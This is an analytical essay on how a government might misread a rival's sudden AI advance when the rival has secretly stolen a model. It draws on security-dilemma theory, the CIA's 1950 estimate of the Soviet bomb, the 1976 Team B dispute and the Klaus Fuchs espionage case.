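If B stole the model, the first two premises are false. B's best system improved, but B's researchers are working at the same pace as before. B paid for a spy or a break-in and for the chips to run the copy, not for a crash program or the 4.5 times as much compute that A may have inferred from the jump. A cautious government that would never fund a crash program might well agree to that.

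If A is sure that B made a huge effort but sees no new data centers, it may conclude that B hid them and take the secrecy as further proof of bad intentions.

The third premise is doubtful even without theft. The Soviet atomic program was enormously expensive even with stolen secrets, so the first two premises were largely true in 1949, but the conclusion still didn't follow. Soviet leaders had an excellent defensive reason to spend almost anything to end the American monopoly on the bomb. Before the Soviet test, some American strategists had argued that Americans should expect such an effort and not be suspicious of it.

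### Fear and greed

The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) credits John Herz with coining the term "security dilemma" in 1950. If each side keeps responding to the other's precautions, hostility escalates and nobody ends up better off.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why governments often don't notice that they are in such a spiral. A government knows that its own weapons are for defense, and it assumes that its rival knows this too. If the rival arms anyway, the government concludes that it is planning aggression rather than acting out of fear. The third premise in A's argument depends on the same assumption, because B's supposed effort looks excessive only if B had nothing to fear from A.

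Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts start. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor that thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute, as Hitler did after the Munich agreement of 1938, and the remedy is firmness. In the spiral model, two states that mostly want safety frighten each other into a conflict neither intended, as many people have understood the outbreak of the First World War, and the remedy is reassurance. A needs to know which kind of rival it has, because concessions encourage an aggressor and firmness alarms a frightened state. In *Fear factor*, Glaser (2024) calls the two kinds greedy and insecure, and says that deterrence is the standard prescription for greedy rivals but that insecure ones pose a harder problem.

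People's first instinct seems to be deterrence. Joshua Kertzer and two colleagues compared intuitive and deliberate thinking in four studies, including an experiment that put subjects under time pressure and a text analysis of American foreign policy elites in the Cold War. People favored retaliation and standing firm when they thought intuitively but tended toward diplomacy when they thought carefully. Officials who have to respond to a rival's jump within days are likely to rely on intuition.

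A hidden theft also makes B seem greedier than it may be. A did nothing new to threaten B before the jump, so the crash program A imagines looks unprovoked. B can't easily correct the mistake, because reassuring A that there was no such program would mean admitting that it stole the model. B could invite A to inspect its data centers, but if A found too few chips to have trained the model, it might guess that B had stolen it.

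Keeping the theft secret therefore makes it harder for B to reassure its rival. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state doesn't know whether a rising one shares its interests. In the model, limited containment, short of war, reduces what a hostile rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of friendly aims. B could signal friendly aims in some ways, such as settling a border dispute, but it would have trouble sending the most relevant signal, an open account of its AI program.

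### Attacking before the balance changes

A might have a reason to attack even if it thought B had no hostile intentions. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and both would do better to agree on the likely result in advance. One of Fearon's answers is that a rising state can't commit to not using its future strength. It may sincerely promise moderation today, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

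Suppose A and B have a dispute worth 100 points, and A would lose 15 points by fighting a war, whether it won or lost. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 60 minus 15, or 45 points. Suppose also that a peaceful settlement would give each side a share roughly equal to its chance of winning a war. If A expects its chance to fall to 50 percent, a later settlement is worth about 50 points, and A should wait. If A expects its chance to fall to 35 percent, it should fight now. In this simple version, A attacks when it expects to lose more from its declining power than from fighting, unless B can hand over enough in advance to make up the difference.

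The case for attacking B depends on how much more ground B will gain, and A misjudges this when it doesn't know about the theft. If A assumes B's recent pace will continue, it expects B to overtake it within weeks and keep pulling away. But if the theft gave B a one-time gain, B will probably lose ground slowly from then on. A would then be attacking to prevent a further shift in B's favor that isn't going to happen.

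Some evidence suggests that people respond to shifting power as Fearon's theory predicts. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes laboratory games in which the political scientist Kai Quek tested two of Fearon's causes of war separately. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, hiding information from the players made no significant difference.

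Governments have to guess how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* includes this guesswork in a model of war by having states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. War from commitment problems remains possible, but it is less common than in models where states know what is coming. Uncertainty should likewise make A hesitate to extend one quarter's trend for a year. This reduces the risk of war between A and B only up to a point, because A's record of B's past capability now includes a stolen gain that A has counted as B's own growth.

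*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in arms. If its rivals could see that decision perfectly, the state wouldn't invest, because it would know they would attack before its new weapons were ready, and so there would be no war. If the state can invest secretly, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished arsenal. The rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

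In the example above, let *r* be the probability that B is secretly arming. If B is arming and A waits, A loses 25 points. If attacking costs 15, A should attack when

25*r* > 15

or when *r* is above 60 percent. If A has a cheaper option that would work equally well and cost only 5, perhaps sabotage, the threshold falls to 20 percent. At that threshold, four out of five such attacks would hit a rival that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. Debs and Monteiro introduced their argument to a wider audience with the Iraq War, a case without theft. The United States invaded in 2003 partly to stop weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

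Theft doesn't fit this theory well. Because it is cheap and hard to detect, it should tempt B more than a secret building program would. But by the time A sees the new model, the theft has already succeeded, and attacking can't prevent it.

The theft can also damage A's trust in good evidence. Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case requires that A can see whether B is arming. Suppose A has been counting B's chips accurately and finding no buildup. After the jump, A may decide that B has been fooling its chip counters all along, and dismiss the one source of accurate evidence that B had no crash program.

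### What Chinese and American respondents assumed

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to look for security-dilemma thinking among ordinary people. Their study, published in 2024, used data from 2016. The fullest account of the results outside the paper is in Abbe's *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a US Army War College monograph.

Chinese and American respondents considered two conflicts between their countries, one in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. Both groups thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. The bias was stronger among the Chinese respondents, who viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

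The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first, since scholars often recommend empathy as a cure for the security dilemma. This made Americans more willing to reciprocate when China de-escalated, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate when the United States backed off. They took the American move as a sign of weakness, and thinking about the American point of view strengthened their belief that the United States was a threat.

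Americans might answer differently now. Abbe notes that the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and suspects that American preferences may have become more like Chinese ones. Views have softened a little since, but 71 percent still viewed China unfavorably in 2026.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that scholars expect to reduce mutual fear: defensive weapons can sometimes be told apart from offensive ones, the two economies depend on each other, both countries have nuclear weapons, and each side's fears feed the other's. None of the reminders easily reduced the sense of threat.

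*The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments, also in China and the United States, in which respondents imagined leading a country whose neighbor was acquiring dangerous weapons. Those who led a powerful country found the neighbor more threatening than those who led a weaker one. If this carries over to governments, A's lead in AI may make it more afraid of B's jump.

Kertzer's other work gives some reason to doubt that intelligence analysts are less prone to these errors than survey respondents, even though they know more. A review of 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public found that scholars had exaggerated the differences between the two. In three large experiments on groups, discussion did little to reduce biases that favor aggressive choices. Another experiment found that groups began with higher estimates of an opponent's resolve than individuals did and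 revised them less when new information came in. A committee that settled on "crash program" in the week after a jump might therefore be slow to abandon that explanation.

None of this work tested how people explain a rival's sudden technical success, and people may reason less neatly than A's argument implies. In three other experiments, Quek studied whether paying a cost makes a threat more believable. Determined players were more likely to pay, but their opponents didn't back down as much as the players expected. So observers may infer less from a rival's spending than the third premise implies, and more from their existing beliefs about the rival.

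### The CIA's estimate of April 1950

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, American intelligence agencies spent months arguing over what the bomb implied about Soviet intentions. They started in October, when the theft behind the bomb was still largely hidden. By the time the CIA circulated a draft on February 10, 1950, Klaus Fuchs had confessed, so the theft was partly known.

The agencies couldn't agree, so the CIA published its own view, with the others' objections attached, as *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* (ORE 91-49). Lobner, in *CIA’s 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet’s First Nuclear Test*, dates the estimate to April 6.

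The CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 45 by mid-1951 and 70 to 135 by mid-1953. It thought the stockpile would likely reach 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. That total mattered because the military services estimated that 200 bombs delivered on the right targets might knock the United States out of a war. The mid-1950 estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union probably had only about five bombs even at the end of that year.

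The CIA admitted that it had no factual information about the Soviet leadership's decisions or plans, so it inferred Moscow's intentions from communist doctrine and Russian history. Both suggested that Moscow wanted a communist world under its own control but preferred to achieve this through subversion and revolution, using its army mainly for defense and intimidation. The CIA saw no firm basis for assuming that Moscow intended to start a war with a stronger United States, and it doubted that the bomb had changed this.

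The CIA made one large exception. If Soviet leaders came to believe that a surprise attack could cripple the United States and prevent retaliation, the danger of war would grow. They would probably want to be virtually certain of both, and to have a better bomber than their copy of the American B-29. The CIA therefore urged the United States to protect its bases and bombers, but warned that Moscow, with its "hyper-sensitiveness over security", might see American defensive measures as preparations for an attack. This is an example of the security dilemma, a term Herz introduced that same year.

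| Agency | Position on the CIA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Agreed |
| State Department | A lack of evidence that Moscow plans an attack doesn't show that it has no such plan. It will attack if that looks advantageous, and the bomb may have "decisively changed" whether it does |
| Army | The estimate plays down the threat so much that planners who used it could endanger the country. Withdraw it |
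| Navy | The detailed analysis is mostly sound, but the conclusions don't follow from it and range from no change to alarming change. A major war would come from a plan, not a blunder |
| Air Force | Moscow has held back only because it is weaker. The bomb is meant to put it in a position to destroy the United States, and "we are at war right now" |

The State Department and the Air Force both inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet capability. If the Soviet Union will attack whenever it expects to win, analysts can estimate its intentions by counting its bombs. But if they overestimate the stockpile, they will also overestimate the danger of war.

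But no agency reasoned about Moscow the way A reasons about B. None argued that building the bomb surprisingly fast must have taken an extraordinary effort, and that Moscow must therefore want war. No one mentioned spies in the estimate or the dissents. The theft would have been relevant to how quickly the Soviet Union could develop better bombs by itself, but it mattered much less to the agencies' question, because a bomb built from a stolen design is just as destructive.

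The agencies disagreed mostly because each interpreted the test to fit what it already believed. The Air Force thought communists had always regarded war as necessary for revolution, while the CIA thought they expected capitalism to collapse by itself. One explosion could not settle which view was right. *NSC 68*, a policy paper from the same month, was closer to the Air Force's view. It said the Kremlin had to subvert or destroy the United States to achieve its "fundamental design". American officials were still arguing about Soviet aims in 1976, when a group of outside experts called Team B accused the CIA of underestimating them.

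Later events didn't fully vindicate anyone. The Soviet Union never attacked the United States, which supports the CIA's view, although the Air Force could reply that American strength had deterred it. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval. The CIA had said that a growing stockpile might make Moscow more willing to take risks, but it had expected no significant change in Soviet policy before the end of the year.

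### Whether the theft itself proves hostility

A might answer that none of this matters, because B really did something hostile. It broke into A's systems or corrupted one of A's employees, took the most valuable thing A had, and knew how A would react if A found out. On this view, A is mistaken about B but right to be alarmed.

Much of this is right. B's model can help it hack A's networks this year whether B trained the model or copied it. A rival that has stolen from A once may do so again. If B was already hostile, A would be foolish to relax after learning that B's research program was weaker than it had seemed.

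But states steal secrets from friends as well as enemies. The Soviet Union stole American atomic secrets while the two countries were allies against Germany. In the 1980s Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, passed many classified documents to Israel, a close American partner. An insecure state that has fallen behind in AI has at least as much reason to steal a leading model as a greedy one, so A can learn little from the theft about which of the two it is facing.

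Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose A initially thinks B is 30 percent likely to be seeking advantage and 70 percent likely to be seeking safety. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What A believes B did | Chance if B seeks advantage | Chance if B seeks safety | A's new probability that B seeks advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a secret crash program | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| Stole a model | 50% | 40% | 35% |

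A state seeking advantage is three times as likely to run a crash program as a state seeking safety, which would often find it too expensive. The state seeking advantage is only slightly more likely to steal, because theft is cheap enough to appeal to both. So A should be somewhat more suspicious of B after a theft, but much less so than if B had really run a crash program.

Details of the theft could change these numbers. If B also left itself hidden access to A's power grid, or risked a major crisis to get the model, that would be much stronger evidence of hostility than copying a file. If employees of a company in B stole the model to impress investors, and B's government found out only later or not at all, the theft would show little about what that government wants.

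If B is in fact hostile, A's mistaken belief in the crash program may make it about as suspicious as it should be. But A would then spend its time looking for secret data centers that B never built, while B's spy kept working in A's laboratory.

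## Team B and the 1976 dispute over Soviet intentions

A government that doubts its analysts' explanation of a rival can ask other people for a second one. The United States did this in 1976, when outside experts known as Team B used the intelligence agencies' own secret data to write a competing estimate of what the Soviet Union wanted. The two sides disagreed about what Soviet missiles were for, not how Soviet engineers had built them, and neither side thought the dispute involved theft.

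### Why the agencies got a competitor

After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, the agencies underestimated them. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff, a former CIA estimator who later worked on arms control, blames an assumption that Moscow wanted only a satisfactory deterrent, which a few hundred protected missiles could have provided. He finds the mistake hard to understand because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs.

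By the mid-1970s, critics of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, thought the estimates were still too complacent. Several sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent citizens who reviewed the agencies' work. The board's chairman, George Anderson, asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis" in August 1975, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to examine the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

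The board and Bush set up three panels. Two studied narrow technical subjects, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The third studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor; Thomas Wolfe of RAND; and two retired generals, Daniel Graham and John Vogt. Five advisers joined them, including Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC 68 in 1950, and Paul Wolfowitz of the government's arms control agency. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says openly that the organizers chose people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". The team had at most twelve weeks to do its work.

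### The charge of reading Moscow through American eyes

Team B's argument started with the limits of the agencies' evidence. Satellites and listening posts are good at counting missiles but can't show why a country wants them. Analysts have to assume a purpose, and Team B argued that the agencies' analysts had unconsciously assumed an American one. Such mirror-imaging had made the bomber forecasts of the 1950s too high, but Team B thought it had now made the estimates too low.

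According to Team B, Americans generally thought that nuclear war would be mutual suicide, that a country needed only enough weapons to deter one, and that military spending took money from better uses. The estimates attributed much the same views to Soviet leaders and repeatedly said that competition from the civilian economy would limit Soviet forces. Team B found good evidence only of competition within the Soviet military.

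Team B thought Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons as one of many tools for gaining influence and, if necessary, fighting and winning a war. It also complained that the agencies judged each Soviet program separately. A civil defense program might look unimportant by itself, but it looked more serious alongside hardened command posts and more accurate missiles.

Much of this criticism was sound. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a review drafted that February by the intelligence director's own staff, upheld the charge of mirror-imaging and concluded that closer reading of Soviet military writings in the 1960s would have made analysts more ready to expect a very large missile force. But it rejected the charge in some areas, including submarine detection, where, in the staff's view, the agencies had reached their conclusions by analysis. It described Team B's own view of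 Soviet aims as "asserted, not documented".

Team B sometimes reasoned from American practice too. The agencies disagreed about whether the Soviets meant their new Backfire bomber for targets near the Soviet Union or in the United States. Team B pointed out that the US Air Force planned to send its FB-111 against the Soviet Union, even though that plane had a shorter range without refueling. This showed that the Soviets could use the Backfire against America, but it was weak evidence that they meant to, because the Soviet Union had far more enemies within a medium bomber's range than the United States did.

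### From forces and doctrine to intentions

The official estimate for 1975 said that the "scope and vigor" of Soviet programs raised "the elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted nuclear superiority. Team B also cited the programs' "scope and vigor" but said they left "little reasonable doubt" that it did. Both reports described the same weapons, so the weapons alone cannot explain Team B's greater confidence.

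Team B based its view of Soviet intentions partly on the size of the buildup, which it said "certainly exceeds any requirement for mutual deterrence". Garthoff objects that the same argument would apply to the United States. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 through 1972, but the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. The United States then began putting several warheads on each missile, and in 1980 it still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. If the United States could build that many weapons for deterrence, the size of the Soviet force wasn't enough to show that Moscow wanted more than deterrence.

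A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate, and Team B took this as further proof of how highly Moscow valued military power. But the agencies had counted most of the major weapons from satellites. If the Soviet Union had spent twice the estimate on roughly the same forces, its factories may simply have been inefficient.

Team B relied heavily on Soviet doctrine as evidence of Soviet intentions. Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight and win a nuclear war, and US intelligence agencies had paid them too little attention. But planning to win a war doesn't show an intention to start one, and Team B itself said that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a general nuclear war if they could.

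Team B also trusted what Soviet leaders told their own officials, because the officials had to act on it, and treated reassuring statements to Westerners as propaganda. That is reasonable up to a point. But Team B attributed Soviet leaders' apparent acceptance of mutual deterrence in the early 1960s to their weakness at the time, and explained their caution in crises the same way. It therefore accepted aggressive statements as evidence of Soviet aims but gave almost no weight to peaceful statements or cautious behavior.

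This theory did make one testable prediction, that the Soviet Union would take more risks as it grew stronger. Its invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 gave the theory some support. But Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could win a nuclear war. In 1981 their intelligence services began a long alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies, which suggests that the Soviet government was not confident of its superiority.

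### The submarine detector nobody had seen

Team B's strangest inference concerned submarines. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, because an enemy had to find them first. Navies usually listen for submarines, but the Soviet Union was also researching ways to detect them without sound, such as by their magnetism or wake. The agencies thought the Soviets had little chance of being able to find and track missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

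Team B reasoned that the Soviets must badly want to find these submarines. They had worked on the problem since the late 1950s, committed themselves in the mid-1960s to methods that don't rely on sound, and increased spending since then. After so much effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some such systems without the Americans noticing, and that they would deploy more.

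Team B thought there was plenty of intelligence about Soviet research on this technology, but it could not find a finished system. It said only that the Soviets "could" have deployed one. Garthoff isn't quite right to say that Team B found it ominous to have no intelligence on Soviet development of the technology.

The reasoning is still backward. Finding no system should lower the probability that one exists, as Army intelligence had argued about missile sites in 1960. If heavy spending put the chance of a working system at 20 percent, and the United States would miss such a system half the time, finding nothing should lower the chance to about 11 percent. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the chance would stay at 20 percent, but it could not rise, because the Americans were certain to find nothing if no system existed. The ordinary explanation for years of research without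 a product is that the research hasn't worked.

Team B made a better argument in the same passage, that the United States had weak grounds for a confident ten-year forecast because it had done little work of this kind itself and didn't fully understand the Soviet research. That was a reason to admit more uncertainty, and Team B did ask for a thorough independent review.

At least one member of Team B understood the problem. *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (CIA, 1976) and the minutes of later meetings show the team discussing whether the Soviets could fire missiles on unusually low paths to reduce American warning time. Wolfowitz said the Soviets tended to conceal important capabilities. Graham warned against making intelligence "prove the negative" and said the agencies could reasonably expect to detect tests of such a system. The finished report has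 no separate paper on the subject. Nobody seems to have asked whether the agencies could also expect to detect tests of the submarine detector.

### What the Senate committee found

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. It thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and could have benefited the agencies earlier. It praised the two technical panels, whose members had held real discussions with the government's analysts.

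The committee was much harder on Pipes's panel. It said the organizers had chosen the members in a way that "predetermined" the outcome, and that the members represented only one part of expert opinion. The panel had also spent much of its time criticizing old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the new one. Garbled details then leaked to the press, and the committee could not establish who was responsible.

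The minutes support the finding on selection. At their first meeting, a month before most of their briefings, the members agreed that the official estimate wrongly treated the Soviet military effort as basically defensive, and that they would write a "lawyer's brief". They were experienced and may already have had good reasons for this view. They also disagreed on some points. In September Graham said the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a bonus. Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted to make America reluctant to use its nuclear weapons.

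The committee also accepted several criticisms of the agencies. The 1976 estimate included too little about Soviet objectives to be useful, and it didn't connect Soviet weapons with the rest of Soviet policy. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee wanted the agencies to state their assumptions in future estimates, show disagreements openly, and point out where they departed from earlier estimates.

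Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had deliberately avoided judging which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who also defended Team B, suggested judging each argument by how well it predicted and explained events.

### How the forecasts turned out

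Team B does badly on Moynihan's test.

| Subject | What Team B wrote in 1976 | What Americans later learned |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | The Soviet Union had 235 |
| Mobile missiles | The SS-16 program would continue, and the Soviets could turn shorter-range SS-20s into ICBMs | They deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| Missile defense | Mobile parts could help form a significant defense | They fielded no mobile system |
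| Civil defense | On its current course, it could hold losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | By 1980 the CIA expected 15 million immediate deaths even after full sheltering and evacuation |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to limit nuclear forces | Total military spending grew only about 2 percent a year after 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew |
| Soviet ambitions | Moscow might expect, within ten years, enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests | Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking radical disarmament |

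Some of these entries describe what the Soviets could do, not what Team B predicted they would do. Garthoff goes a little too far in saying that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, since the agencies' own staff had upheld several. Team B also correctly expected the Soviet Union to deploy large numbers of SS-20s, but nearly all of its errors were in the same direction.

The CIA reviewed its own record in an April 1989 study, *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*. According to Garthoff, who draws on the study, every annual estimate from 1974 through 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its nuclear forces. The agencies expected 10 of 17 new weapons systems too early and only one too late. In 1975 they forecast that the Soviets would replace 94 percent of their old heavy bombers by 1985, but the Soviets replaced about 15 percent.

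By 1976 the official estimates were already too high in several ways, and Team B was pushing them higher. It had correctly identified the mistakes of the 1960s, but it corrected for them after the estimators had stopped making them. One participant in the September meetings, whose name was redacted, had warned that the estimates alternated between periods of overestimation and underestimation.

The missile-accuracy panel qualifies the Senate's findings because it shows that a well-run competition can still give the wrong answer when the evidence is poor. Its members thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the agencies believed, although they had no data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. The Senate committee admired the panel's cooperation with the analysts, but the panel's accuracy estimates were too high. The agencies made a similar error from 1977 to 1980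 because of misleading test results, not because of Team B.

### Defenders and critics

Pipes's side answered the charge of bias by saying that the board had asked whether the data could support a more threatening view of Soviet aims, so it made sense to ask people who held that view. Moynihan pointed out that a similar exercise in 1962 would naturally have chosen people who had doubted the missile gap. Pipes was still contesting what the subtitle of *Team B*, his October 1986 essay in Commentary, called "the myth".

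The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* credits the team with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified. But Team B's effect on the estimates seems to have been smaller. Garthoff thinks that it encouraged the military agencies' dissents and made some CIA language more cautious, but that later changes to the estimates of Soviet forces came from new evidence. The Senate committee rejected a newspaper report that Team B had completely reversed the 1976 estimate.

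Garthoff thinks Team B's members were more interested in promoting hard-line views than in improving the estimates. Anne Cahn's 1998 history of the episode is titled *Killing Detente: The Right Attacks the CIA*. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the official estimate bleaker.

### Was it politicization?

Politicization means shaping an intelligence judgment to suit a policy instead of the evidence. Officials can do it by ordering a change or by choosing analysts whose answer they already know. Analysts can also do it themselves by avoiding conclusions their superiors won't like.

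Team B noticed that between 1967 and 1972 the agencies had changed their view of how far cost would limit Soviet missile defenses, and that the changes roughly matched shifts in American policy on missile defense and arms control. It called this a strong circumstantial case that policy had driven the estimates. The CIA staff review disagreed and traced the low missile forecasts of the late 1960s to specific technical judgments, such as how long existing construction programs would last. But it conceded that analysts had little evidence about what limited Soviet arms production.

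A case from the same period went in the opposite direction, and it is clearer because both the political pressure and the resulting change are on record. In 1969 an aide to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird objected to a paragraph in a draft estimate stating that the Soviets would not find it feasible to build a force that could attack the United States without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The intelligence director, Richard Helms, removed the paragraph, and the State Department put it back as a dissent.

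The evidence about Team B is weaker. The board framed the question and helped choose the members in a way that made an alarming answer very likely. That is a kind of political influence, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote something they didn't believe. At their December meeting, Pipes and others looked for ways to publish their views, including in unclassified articles, while Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would be used to discredit them. Their wish to publish doesn't show that they leaked the report.

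### Competing estimates when the cause is unknown

The government could learn almost nothing from the mere fact that Team B reached an alarming conclusion. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival wants superiority. If a panel would report that the rival wants superiority 95 percent of the time when it does and 90 percent of the time when it does not, the panel's report should raise the official's estimate only to 31 percent. If those rates were 80 and 30 percent, the report should raise it to 53 percent. A one-sided panel can still be useful for the arguments and evidence it finds, but only if readers check them one by one.

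Country A might want to set up a Team B after country B's jump. Its agencies might think that B has better researchers than they had realized, while the critics on Team B argue that B is secretly building enormous data centers. Both explanations credit B with more ability than it has, and the two teams could argue for months about how dangerous B is without either considering theft. A would do better to divide the teams by cause, with one arguing for theft and another for ordinary progress, and to make each team say in advance what evidence would count against its explanation.

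One of Team B's recommendations would help with this. Every major estimate would include a review of the past two to ten years of forecasts on the same subject, written by analysts who hadn't made those forecasts. In 1976 such a review would have covered the low forecasts of the 1960s, and one going back somewhat further would also have covered the missile gap. A riskier recommendation was to have a new group of outsiders write a competing estimate, perhaps every second year, and send it straight to the president without prior review by the agencies. That would protect the outsiders from pressure, but it would also let an inference like the one about the submarine detector reach the president unchallenged.

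Competing teams can't correct for something missing from the data they share. In 1976 John Walker's spy ring was selling US Navy secrets to Moscow, and neither side in the dispute knew about it. Team B wrote that the Soviets had certainly recognized by the late 1960s that they were behind in detecting submarines by sound and in making their own submarines quiet. Walker, who began spying about that time, may have helped them recognize it. The team had considered inviting James Angleton, the CIA's former head of counterintelligence, to brief it, but he is not among the experts it thanked.

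## American views of Soviet atomic competence after Klaus Fuchs was exposed

The case of the first Soviet atomic bomb can show how people's views change when they learn of a theft, unlike the Team B dispute, in which nobody knew about John Walker's spying. American officials discovered the Soviet test in September 1949. They learned about the most important theft behind it about five months later, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory.

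The case counts as mostly hidden theft until February 1950 and as known theft after that. Once Britain had convicted another physicist, Alan Nunn May, of atomic spying in 1946, officials knew that Moscow had stolen something, but not that it had a detailed design for the bomb.

### Forecasts, filters and debris

Nearly all American forecasts made before the first Soviet test predicted too late a date. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) reports that in April 1947 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, thought the Soviets were a decade away. In its first estimate, in October 1946, the CIA expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the agency's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953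 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) observes that analysis had made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

The Air Force had been building a system to detect foreign atomic tests since 1947. According to Northrup and Rock, the weather-plane filter that first picked up traces of the Soviet test read 85 counts per minute, 35 above the official threshold. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. On that record alone, another false alarm was likely.

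More samples settled the matter. American planes collected more air, British planes sampled the same air mass north of Scotland, and the Navy found traces in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C. Los Alamos and Tracerlab, a private contractor, analyzed the material separately.

An atomic explosion creates many radioactive substances at once. Each decays at a known rate, so chemists can estimate the date of the explosion from how much of each is left. The Air Force estimated that the test took place between August 27 and 30. The debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core surrounded by a uranium tamper, a layer that holds the core together slightly longer as it explodes.

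The news spread slowly within the CIA. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) reports that on September 9 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the first hypothesis for the contamination was an atomic explosion in Asia. But the article also notes that on September 20 the CIA's estimates office, which had little contact with scientific intelligence work, produced a paper that still called mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

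The debris could not show where the design came from. Like the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, the Soviet bomb had a plutonium core and a uranium tamper. It largely followed the Nagasaki design because spies at Los Alamos had described that design in detail, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The First Nuclear Weapons*. But a capable team working alone could have made the same basic choices. The US government's official account of its bomb project, published in 1945, explained how reactors make plutonium and what a tamper does. To prove copying, analysts would have needed details that two independent teams were unlikely to share, such as the exact dimensions of the parts, and the explosion had destroyed those.

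### Explanations before the arrest

In his September 23 announcement of the Soviet test, Truman said that other nations were bound to develop atomic energy eventually and that the government had always taken this into account.

Hillenkoetter was similarly calm when he testified to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on October 17. He said the CIA had been wrong by only a few months, which was true of the earliest date it had given for a Soviet bomb but not of the date it had considered most probable. Burr recounts that Senator Edwin Johnson doubted the Soviets could have found the best method without outside help. Hillenkoetter replied that Soviet science was highly proficient.

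Johnson had guessed correctly about the design, but he had no evidence of a theft, and competent scientists would also have chosen a good method. Hillenkoetter was right about Soviet science but credited it with work that spies had done.

Inside the CIA, Willard Machle, the head of scientific intelligence, blamed the agency's uranium estimates. The United States controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Western analysts had concluded that this shortage would hold the Soviet program back, no matter how much help it got from spies or German scientists.

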